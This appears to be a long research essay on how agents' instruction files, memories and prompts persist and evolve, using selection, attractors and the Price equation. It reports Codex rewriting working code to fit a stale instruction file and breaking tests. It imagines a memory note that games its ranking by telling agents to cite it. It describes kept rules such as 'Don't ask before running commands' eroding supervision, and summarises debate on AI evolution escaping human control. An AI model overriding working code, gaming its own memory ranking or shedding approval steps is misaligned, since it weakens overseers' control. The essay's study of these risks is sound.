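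Maintainers do correct some outdated instructions. In 2026 the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For the next 13 days, a skill still contained an instruction for agents to avoid that version's features. An AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction to update a document for 24 days after the document had ceased to exist. Xu and Wu (2026) chose these cases as illustrations in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, so the cases don't show how quickly teams usually make such corrections.

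A stale line can have a large effect until someone corrects it. Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, one might call for printing messages and the other for writing them to a log. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence, 91.4% of choices matched the code.

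*When Instruction Files Go Stale* includes the control that the previous experiment lacks, a version of each project with the stale line removed. Agents given an outdated test command always used it, but only 1 of 80 runs used it without the line. When the stale line described an outdated procedure, agents in 20 of 80 runs still went to the old folder after the line was removed. No file now named that folder, but they guessed it from the structure of the code. Some behaviour that seems to come from an old instruction would therefore occur without it.

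In 20 of its 80 runs in Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those runs the project's own tests then failed. If a team accepted such a change, the stale line would become true again, and Treude and Baltes's program would not flag it. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their surroundings in ways that affect their own survival, as beavers do by building dams. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can act on things that never reproduce. A line that lasts because agents alter the code to fit it might be an example, though the failed tests would probably lead most teams to reject the change.

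### Whether widely kept files are useful

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and ran four agents on each task, using Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Mini and the small open model Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with a file that a model had just generated, and once with the developers' file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of problems from popular projects.

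| Tasks | File compared with no file | Change in success rate (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by a model | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lesser-known projects | Generated by a model | −2 | 0.37 |
| Lesser-known projects | Written by developers | +2.4 | 0.21 |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect.) None of these changes is statistically significant, but the agents cost 20% and 23% more to run with generated files and up to 19% more with the developers' files.

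The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. But the overviews that many files contain didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. An instruction can evidently change an agent's behavior a lot while barely changing its chance of success.

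Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of supplying the same kind of information. The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 runs, with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. In one condition the agents had no instruction file. In another they had the full file in context throughout, and in the last they had a set of wiki pages to consult when they chose:

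| Condition | Claude Code, 15 tasks (% passed) | Codex, 17 tasks (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full file | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Wiki pages | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Khatri estimates that the conditions differ by less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. The evidence for these limits is weak because, by Khatri's own calculation, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

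Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few of the hidden tests, since one more fact might have made them pass. In one, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure when it should have renewed a login token in advance. The agent had the facts it needed about the project but chose the wrong design. Supplying the real AGENTS.md didn't turn any of these near misses into a pass.

One file, from a compiler project, did seem to save time. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. With only five tasks, this could be chance. But the instruction about database tests might have a similar benefit, and a count of completed tasks would not show it.

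Such counts also leave out other benefits. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote their tests to accept any working solution, so following a team's conventions did not raise an agent's score. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied how code quality changed after projects adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in those without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. The files may not have caused the difference, since teams that write them may be more careful in general, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis.

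These results don't rule out selection for usefulness, because selection depends on differences between files, not on their average effect. If half the files raised an agent's success rate by 7 points and the other half lowered it by 3, the average gain would be only 2 points, but selection could still favor the helpful half. However, if teams had been reliably keeping the files that help agents finish tasks, the average should by now be clearly positive. They have had little time to do so, since the AGENTS.md format dates only from August 2025. Teams may also be keeping files for other reasons, such as that the advice reads well or that agent companies recommend it, or they may simply not be deleting them.

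One result suggests that retention and usefulness may be connected. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Developers had kept their files and edited many of them, whereas the generated files were fresh drafts. But the two groups also had different authors, so people may just have written better files from the start. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same tasks with the first committed version of each file and with the current one, then restoring the deleted lines to see whether they had been less useful than the lines that stayed.

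### Selection by construction in M★

In *M★*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which better-scoring text leaves more descendants by design. Each individual is a memory program, Python code that controls how an agent stores and retrieves what it has learned. The program includes the record format, the code that reads and writes records, and instructions for the agent.

The process starts with a few simple programs. In each of 20 rounds, the system tests a program on a set of validation tasks, and a coding agent studies the failures and proposes a change. If the changed program doesn't run, the agent tries to repair it, and after a fixed number of failed repairs the system discards it. A working program joins the pool. The system then picks the next parent $P_i$ with probability

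$$\Pr(P_i) = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{J}(P_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{J}(P_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the score on the validation tasks and $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours high scorers. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a program that scored 0.1 higher than another would be 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. Programs with low scores stay in the pool, so most of the selection works through reproduction, not deletion. After the last round, the researchers take the best program and test it on new tasks.

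This meets Lewontin's conditions literally. The programs vary, each child is an edited copy of a known parent, and the score determines how often a program reproduces. Pan and colleagues compared M★ with nine alternatives, including an agent with no memory, and M★ came first on seven of eight measures. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it scored 0.459, against 0.373 for the next best. But on ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings, it scored 0.700, while one alternative scored 0.820.

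Variety in the pool also mattered. When the system always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the LoCoMo score fell from 0.459 to 0.381. When it kept only the current best program, the score fell to 0.318. We would expect this under Godfrey-Smith's framework, since selection needs variation.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from selection. The coding agent reads the failures before each change, so its edits are a strong form of guided variation. Pan and colleagues tested four reduced versions of the system on LoCoMo, but none chose parents at random. A version that did would show how much the edits could improve the system without selection among parents.

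Selecting programs for high scores on one kind of task also specialised them for that task. When the researchers moved the best programs to other kinds of task, five of six did worse than the simple program the search had started from. A team that chose its instruction file by benchmark score could expect a similar drop if its work later changed.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In M★, people set the goal and a program selects which text to keep. Whether this makes the process less Darwinian is part of a broader dispute about the evolution of AI systems.

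In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. In a reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, since these don't specify who or what does the selecting. But they argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Foresight can shape both the new variants and the choice among them, and they consider the choice more important.

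Boudry and Friederich draw a comparison with domestication, which they define by control over reproduction. Breeders who let only gentle dogs reproduce get gentle dogs, although selection in the wild often favours aggression. Calling an animal domesticated means that its breeders' aims explain its traits, so it can still be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are. Boudry and Friederich find talk of "selfish" genes gratuitous when a person is plainly doing the selecting, as in the claim that spaniels' genes use floppy ears to manipulate people. A population goes feral when it escapes breeders' control and reproduces by itself.

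The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI may be moving toward the second. Their main recommendation, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that the reproduction of AI systems stay under complete and centralised human control.

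Instruction files are already beyond centralised control, because anyone can copy a text file. Müller and his co-authors argue against Boudry and Friederich that where many users copy and modify templates for agents, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people who select are still breeders, even when there are many of them with different tastes. Medieval crop varieties, for example, came from countless farmers' decisions, often unconscious, with no central programme. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that every lineage will evolve the same undesirable trait.

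A team that writes and reviews its own CLAUDE.md is a breeder on either account. A public collection of skills is harder to classify. Boudry's answer works well if users choose skills for what the skills do. But suppose that models load skills with broad descriptions more often, and that users keep the skills they see in use. Descriptions would then grow broader over time, even if no user wanted this and no author planned it. People would make every choice, but the trend would come from how their choices combine. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeding that has effects nobody intended, and he placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Many of the filters on stored text probably belong in this middle category.

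In July 2026, *PNAS* published a commentary in which Boudry condensed these arguments and said the original paper overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, or "phenotype", which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against grave threats. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores the cost of giving up a technology's benefits. He grants that judging by behaviour has risks, but points out that dog breeders relied on it for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

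Maintainers of stored text are in the opposite position to the breeders. They can read every word of an instruction file, which corresponds to the genotype, but may never see how an agent behaves with and without it. Reading can reveal a dangerous instruction that tests would miss. If a line causes a disaster in one run out of a thousand, there is an 82% chance that a test of 200 runs will not produce one. But wording that looks harmless can have harmful effects, as the small model's spreadsheet advice did when Gemini read it. The worry about judging by behaviour therefore applies most to text that teams choose by benchmark alone.

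Müller and his co-authors also argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison, because breeders select them for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control. The stored text people choose to keep can affect how easy an agent is to control. A team might keep the line "Don't ask before running commands" because it saves time, and delete a rule that requires approval because it causes delays. Each choice would be deliberate and sensible on its own, but together they would leave the agent with less supervision. Boudry would correctly call this breeding, since people controlled every step, but the loss of supervision would still be a problem.

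### Text that an agent both writes and prunes

In a memory store, the same model may write the notes, decide which to delete and later act on the rest. People don't control which notes last, so the notes aren't fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. But they argue that even without human control, an advanced AI's evolution would be no blinder than breeding by people if the AI directed it according to explicit aims.

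This argument depends on foresight, which current models may lack when they judge notes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 scored lower when it managed its own memory freely than when it had no notes. It may have chosen every note for a reason, but it couldn't predict which ones would help. An intelligent selector's choices can therefore be almost random with respect to usefulness. Researchers could measure a model's foresight by having it rank its notes by expected usefulness before a task, then rerunning the task with one note removed at a time to see which had helped.

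Codex's ranking of memories combines the two scenarios. People at OpenAI chose the criterion, as a breeder would, but agents decide the outcome by citing notes as they work, and usually nobody checks whether a much-cited note is any good. Suppose a consolidation happened to produce the sentence "Cite this note whenever you run tests". If agents obeyed, the note would rise in the ranking whether or not it helped them. It would last because it got agents to cite it, not because anyone valued it. Talk of selfish replicators, which Boudry and Friederich find gratuitous for spaniels, would therefore help explain why the note survived.

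Boudry makes a related argument that a language model in use can only appear to deceive, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That may be true of the model, but whether a ranked store keeps a note does depend on what agents do after reading it. The text that models keep can therefore have one thing Boudry considers missing from deployed models, feedback between behaviour and persistence, though this falls well short of a note having aims of its own.

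Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems especially useful but say that it needs measurable thresholds. They would add an assessment of five properties to existing risk management: whether a system can start copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in heritable form, whether it can vary them, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it can act on the outside world. A coding agent with a ranked memory store has the last four properties, but it ordinarily cannot start copies of itself, because a person or company decides when to start another agent and whether to give it the old notes.

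Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and collections of tools. Git already keeps such records for instruction files, but a memory store that a model rewrites in place usually has none.

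## How to tell selection from reconstruction

Records of descent show which text came from which, but not why the later version resembles the earlier one. Suppose "use one worker" has stayed in a team's notes through ten rewrites. The models may have copied it accurately, the team may have discarded the versions that dropped it, or every model may have been likely to write it anyway. The final text fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires seeing how the notes changed between rewrites or running an experiment that deliberately changes them.

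### Simulated traditions that need no copying

Alberto Acerbi and three colleagues used simulations in *Culture without copying or selection* to test whether a tradition can stay stable without accurate copying or selection. Each cultural item is a point on a square, with two coordinates between −1 and 1 that might stand for the length and width of an arrowhead. A simulation starts with 100 points scattered at random, and at every step 100 new points replace the old ones. Each new point is generated from one old point and lands some distance from it.

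The researchers varied how a new point gets its input and how it moves. The input is either an old point picked at random or whichever of two old points is nearer the centre, which amounts to selection. The move is either a copying error, which is usually small and equally likely in any direction, or a convergent transformation, which tends to head toward the centre and covers anything from no distance to twice the input's distance from the centre.

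With random inputs and small copying errors, the population barely moved from one step to the next, but the errors added up and its average position drifted over time. Selection stopped the drift. Convergent transformation also stopped it, without any selection, as the points gathered at the centre and stayed there. Accurate copying alone therefore gives only short-term stability, and a file that has hardly changed over a few edits may still be drifting.

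A second model combined copying errors with convergent transformation, without selection. The population settled where convergent transformation alone would have taken it. Smaller copying errors strengthened this effect rather than holding the points where they were, because points that had come near the centre were less likely to stray. By the same reasoning, if programs copy most notes exactly and an AI model occasionally rewrites one, the notes could still end up in the form the AI model tends to produce, as long as nothing else favours some notes over others.

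### Two signatures of the underlying process

In the third model, all the points started bunched in one corner, and both processes brought them to the centre. Under selection, the population moved in small steps, and new points stayed about equally close to their inputs throughout. Under convergent transformation, the first new points landed far from their inputs, and the population jumped toward the centre. After that, each generation closely resembled the one before.

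After a model upgrade, stored notes may also be far from the forms that the new model tends to write. If the first rewrite changes the notes a lot and later rewrites change them little, reconstruction is the likely cause. Slow change is harder to interpret because, as Acerbi and colleagues point out, weak convergent transformation can also look gradual. A jump is therefore better evidence of attraction than a slow shift is of selection.

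Population size also helps distinguish the two. Convergent transformation took about as long to settle with 10 points as with 100 or 1,000, while selection settled faster in larger populations. The researchers explain that a larger population is more likely to contain a point close to the centre for selection to pick. But part of the difference may come from how they measured settling. They counted a population as settled once its average position moved by no more than 0.01 in a step, and the average of ten points fluctuates more than the average of a thousand. A small population under selection could therefore reach the centre but not count as settled for a while, because copying errors keep moving its average.

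This second clue would be hard to use on instruction files outside the laboratory. A popular project has more copies of its file but also more people correcting the original, so comparing large and small populations would mix the two influences.

### Language models playing the telephone game

The researchers put the attractor at the centre of the square in the simulations, but they have to find it in real language models. A theorem gives one reason to expect that it exists. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if each learner in a chain combines the previous learner's output with prior expectations according to the rules of probability, the chain ends up reflecting those expectations, whatever the first learner saw. In an experiment the same year, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's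 answers. Within four generations, whatever relationship they started with had become a rising straight line.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in chains of 50 rewrites. They used six models from 2023 and 2024 and 20 texts written by people. In each chain, the same model repeatedly rephrased a text, took inspiration from it for a new one, or continued it. A program scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, the researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the last version from the first:

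$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

The attractor's position is $I/(1-s)$, the value the line predicts will not change, and its strength is $1-s$. Suppose the line for text length has an intercept $I$ of 60 words and a slope $s$ of 0.4. The attractor is then at 100 words, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 200 words would end at 140, and one of 50 words would end at 80.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the original mattered less when the instruction gave more freedom. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties. The attractors' positions also depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

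The method can represent only one attractor, because it fits a straight line. With both Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two values. The line would place a single attractor somewhere in the range, perhaps where few texts ended up. As Henrich and Boyd argued, having several attractors changes the argument, because texts can then inherit which attractor they are near.

Later work shows that wording can keep changing for hundreds of steps. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models rephrase single sentences over and over. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it soon fell into a loop. Qwen 2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama 3.1 settled on a different pair, which suggests that models have their own attractors. But with the random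 sampling that most applications use, 66% to 76% of GPT-4o-mini's chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rewrites. Even so, a property such as length might settle much sooner than exact wording.

A chain may keep returning to the same few forms without having an attractor. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection among the programs. They recorded each program's skeleton, meaning its structure without details such as which way to turn. The median chain of model-made changes passed through about 10 skeletons, compared with about 143 for a chain in which a conventional algorithm replaced parts of programs at random.

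Gurkan and colleagues interpret this as convergence toward attractors, but accurate inheritance fits some chains better. In the comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton in 300 steps. The count evidently includes the starting program, since another model reached 301 programs in 300 steps, so in that case Claude Sonnet 4 never left the structure it was given. It might have kept a different starting structure just as accurately. To separate attraction from inheritance, researchers have to start chains from different texts and check whether they end up alike, but this comparison used only one starting program.

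### Chains that mix models

After an upgrade, the new model works from text that the old model wrote. Researchers have mostly studied this by alternating two models. In a side experiment, Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B, and the mixed chain's attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites a comparable result by Li, Gao and Wang, in which a chain of two different models amplified bias faster than a chain of one model alone but slower than a chain of the other.

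Models can also differ in how far a conversation partner pulls them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. They first paired each model with a copy of itself and used an embedding of its last turn as its endpoint. Then they paired different models and measured how far each moved toward its partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano 67%. Both also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by about three-quarters of its length, so they ended up somewhere that neither would have reached alone and that a simple average of the endpoints would miss.

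In these experiments, though, both models keep taking part. An upgrade removes the old model, so the notes should eventually reflect only the new model's tendencies and whatever selection adds. The useful measurement is how much a single rewrite changes the notes.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Three agents in turn judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese politician. Each agent read the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous agent's verdict and reasons. When the inherited verdict differed from what the receiving model concluded from the evidence alone, the agent moved, on average, 24% of the way from the inherited verdict back to its own. Agents repeated the inherited verdict exactly in 76% of these cases if the same model had produced it, but in only 53%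 if a different model had.

So a new model may discount its predecessor's text more than the old model would have. But these agents had all the evidence and were told to form their own judgement, which made reconstruction easy. A model would probably rely much more on a note it couldn't reconstruct, such as one about a client's request.

### The Price equation with an attractor

The Price equation, used earlier to divide the spread of a useful rule between selection and editing, can also represent the opposing effects of selection and an attractor. Price devised it to describe changes in gene frequency, but researchers have since applied it to subjects including vaccine escape and cultural transmission, according to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The paper uses it to track traits that change during a model's training although nobody was training for them.

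The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, as *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) emphasises. As before, $z$ is a text's trait, $w$ its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ the average change from parent to offspring. Each parent contributes to the offspring's average in proportion to $w$, so the new average is $\mathrm{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average gives

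$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{E}(wz) - \bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The numerator of the first fraction is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, so this is the earlier equation, with selection in the first term.

Whether a change counts as selection or reconstruction depends on what we count as the individual. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives the example of a story with components ABCDEF that a listener remembers as ADE. The listener transformed one individual if we count stories, but selected three of six if we count components. The same is true when a model cuts an instruction file from six rules to three, so we have to choose the unit before analyzing the change.

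Now suppose that the individuals are notes and the trait is their length in words. Let $m$ be the reader's attractor, the length toward which the model that reads and rewrites the notes tends, and let $x$ be the length of a parent note. The rewritten note has an average length of

$$m + b(x - m)$$

where $b$ is the degree of inheritance, the share of the parent's difference from $m$ that the offspring keeps. If $m$ is 40 words, a note of 60 words becomes one of 58 when $b = 0.9$ and one of 50 when $b = 0.5$. At $b = 1$ the model preserves the length on average, and at $b = 0$ it ignores the old note's length completely.

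Suppose too that longer notes are more likely to become parents, so that the parents' average is $S$ words above the average $\bar z$ of the whole population. The offspring's average is then $m + b(\bar z + S - m)$, and subtracting $\bar z$ gives the change over one round:

$$\Delta \bar z = bS - (1-b)(\bar z - m)$$

Selection lengthens the notes by $bS$, because the offspring inherit only a share $b$ of the parents' advantage. Rewriting pulls them back toward $m$, and the pull grows as they get further away. In Price's terms, selection contributes $S$ and rewriting contributes $-(1-b)(\bar z + S - m)$, which add up to the same change. The change is zero when

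$$\bar z^* = m + \frac{bS}{1-b}$$

Selection can thus hold the notes away from the attractor, but the distance depends heavily on $b$. When $S$ is 1, it is 9 words at $b = 0.9$ and only 1 word at $b = 0.5$. The formula also gives the speed of change, since each round multiplies the remaining gap to the equilibrium by $b$:

| Degree of inheritance, $b$ | Distance from the attractor when $S = 1$ | Rounds to close half of any gap |
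|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 0.76 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.76 corresponds to the 24% return that Hsu and colleagues measured, although they studied verdicts rather than notes. The model has precedents, including *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025), which combines selection with reversion to a default in a theory of how beliefs pass between generations.

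### How a new model moves the equilibrium

Suppose the team upgrades to a model that tends to write 60 words instead of 40. The amount selection adds, $bS/(1-b)$, stays the same, so the equilibrium rises by exactly 20 words, from 49 to 69 if $b$ is 0.9 and from 41 to 61 if it is 0.5.

The notes take several rewrites to get there. At $b = 0.9$, the first rewrite adds only 2 of the 20 words, and the first ten add 13 in total. At $b = 0.5$, the first rewrite adds 10 words and the next nine add almost all the rest. A team that inspects its notes soon after an upgrade could therefore conclude that they survived intact when most of the change is still to come.

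Researchers can't tell from the average length alone whether selection has affected the notes. Notes that average 49 words could come from a model that tends to write 40, with selection adding 9, or from one that tends to write 49 with no selection. To find out, researchers could give the model notes of many lengths, have it rewrite each one once, and fit a line to a plot of the new lengths against the old. The slope of the line is $b$, and $m$ is the length at which the line predicts no change.

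This is the method of Perez and colleagues applied to one rewrite instead of 50. If $b$ is constant, the slope over 50 rewrites is $b^{50}$. An attractor with a strength of 0.9 on their scale has a slope of 0.1 over those 50 rewrites, so $b$ is about 0.955. At that value, selection with $S = 1$ could keep notes roughly 21 words away from the attractor. An attractor that dominates a long chain may therefore be weak enough in each rewrite for selection to counteract it.

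Researchers have to assign the notes at random, or the slope can be misleading. Suppose each project needs notes of a certain length, these lengths have a variance of 9 across projects, and other influences add a variance of 1. Even if the model ignored every old note, the old and new notes from the same project would be similar in length, and the slope would be $9/(9+1)$, or 0.9. Biologists face the same problem when young birds may resemble their parents because they share a nest, and they solve it by moving eggs between nests. Researchers can similarly give models notes from other projects' stores, or notes they have lengthened or shortened.

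### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes a single attractor. If there were two, notes near each one would drift back to it after small changes. A plot of only the notes near one attractor would then show a low $b$, even though offspring almost always stayed near the same attractor as their parents. The calculation also assumes that $b$ is the same for every note, and it ignores chance, which is unsafe to do for a store of ten notes.

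Constant $S$ is probably the least realistic assumption, because few traits are useful without limit. Suppose that the most useful length is $T$ and that selection weakens as the notes approach it, so that $S = k(T - \bar z)$. The equilibrium is then a weighted average of the useful length and the attractor:

$$\bar z^* = \frac{bk\,T + (1-b)\,m}{bk + 1 - b}$$

With $b = 0.9$, $k = 0.1$ and a most useful length of 60 words, notes written by a model that tends to write 40 words settle at about 49.5 words. Replacing it with a model that tends to write 60 raises the equilibrium to 60, an increase of about 10.5 words, although the models' tendencies differ by 20. Selection for a target length therefore reduces the effect of a new model, whereas selection that always favours longer notes does not.

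An upgrade could also change $b$ and $S$ along with $m$. If the new model discounts old notes more heavily, so that $b$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the equilibrium with constant $S$ moves from 49 to 61 instead of 69. Most of the length that selection had added disappears, even though the team selects as before.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a model rewrites every note in every round. If programs copy most notes exactly and a model rewrites only a fraction $r$ of them, the overall degree of inheritance is $1 - r(1-b)$. When $b$ is 0.5 and the model rewrites a tenth of the notes each round, this is 0.95, and the distance that selection can maintain rises from 1 word to 19. Exact copying therefore helps selection keep text away from an attractor, although in the simulations without selection it only strengthened the attractor's hold.

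### A market with and without selection

Estimating $b$ shows what rewriting does to a text, but measuring selection requires populations that differ only in whether selection operates. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input. For 25 rounds the agents answered arithmetic questions for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, and the model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

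In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. A neutral condition had no money at all. There, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition:

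| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37 to 94 | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37 to 10 | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38 to 67 | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not explain all of the 57-point gain in the first market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where there was no selection. That rise apparently happened because rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate, but it was not statistically significant and could be chance. The neutral populations were also rewritten more often, with 2 replacements per round compared with an average of 0.74 in the first market. If the effect of rewriting is proportional to the number of rewrites, it would explain about 11 of the 57 points.

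The second market gives clearer evidence of selection, because its prompts changed in the opposite direction from those in the neutral condition. Accuracy also collapsed there, although it was not one of the traits the market rewarded or penalised. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so favouring short answers also favoured wrong ones. In the Price equation, accuracy therefore had a negative covariance with the number of offspring.

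Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each prompt's descent. In the token market, an average of 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round. In the neutral condition, where chance alone decided which agents left descendants, 6.7 survived. Since chance can eliminate most lineages, their loss is evidence of selection only if it is greater than chance would produce.

This experiment used the same model to rewrite the prompts and to follow them. It shows that selection can shape text that a model keeps rewriting, but not whether the result would hold if the model changed.

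### Crossing texts with readers

An experiment with one instruction file and two models could settle the question. The experimenter would save the file as it was under the old model, then let the new model rewrite it. Each model would then do the same tasks with the old text, with the rewritten text and with no file. The table gives invented results for the file on database tests, as the percentage of runs in which the agent uses one worker. In this example, the old model uses one worker in 20% of runs without a file.

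| What happened | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, old text | New model, new text | New model, no file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reading changed | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Only the text's effect changed | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| The new model needs no file | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The rewrite suits the new model | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 20 |

In the first two rows, a team would see the same drop from 90% to 50% after the upgrade, but could use the crossed tests to find the cause. If the behaviour returns when the team restores the old model and keeps the rewritten text, the rewrite kept everything the old model needed, and the drop came only from how the new model reads the text. If the behaviour returns only when the team restores the old text, the rewrite lost something.

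If the team compared only the old arrangement with the new one, it would see 90% before and after in the last two rows, and might assume that the file had passed its effect on. But in the third row, the new model would have used one worker anyway. In the fourth, the new model followed the old text poorly but rewrote it in a form that it follows well, perhaps after checking the tests itself.

Crossing texts with readers shows what changed, but detecting selection would require many separate populations of files, which breeders call lines. In half of the lines, the files that help agents most would become the parents of the next round. In the other half, a program would replace the same number of files but pick the parents at random. The old model would rewrite the offspring in every line until the two groups differed. Then all selection would stop, and the new model would take over the rewriting.

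Stopping selection at that moment matters because continued selection could recreate a difference that the new model had erased. Suppose the selected lines average 49 words and the others 40, and the new model tends to write 60, so both groups will get longer. If the notes inherit length with $b = 0.9$ under the new model, the 9-word gap will still be about 5 words after five rewrites. If the new model reconstructs the notes without regard to the old ones, the gap will vanish at the first rewrite. A gap that lasts through several rewrites by the new model would show that the notes had inherited the difference that selection produced under the old model.

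Length is easy to measure, but researchers should also compare the files' effects. They could give files from both groups to both models, alongside the runs with no file, to see whether selection had improved the files for both models or only for the old one.

The instruction to rewrite must be chosen as carefully as the models. In the programming experiment of Gurkan and colleagues, the same model produced fewer than 10 different programs in 300 steps under one instruction and more than 250 under another. The wording therefore has to stay the same when the model changes, and it should resemble what teams normally use. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may make a chain artificially stable.

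Each founding file could also carry a harmless detail that no model could work out for itself, such as an invented ticket number. How often the numbers survive rewriting would show how well the models copy details they cannot reconstruct.

The crossed tests require access to the old model, so customers of closed models have to run the tests before the company retires it. Openly released weights have no such deadline, so researchers could repeat the whole experiment on models that companies stopped offering years ago.
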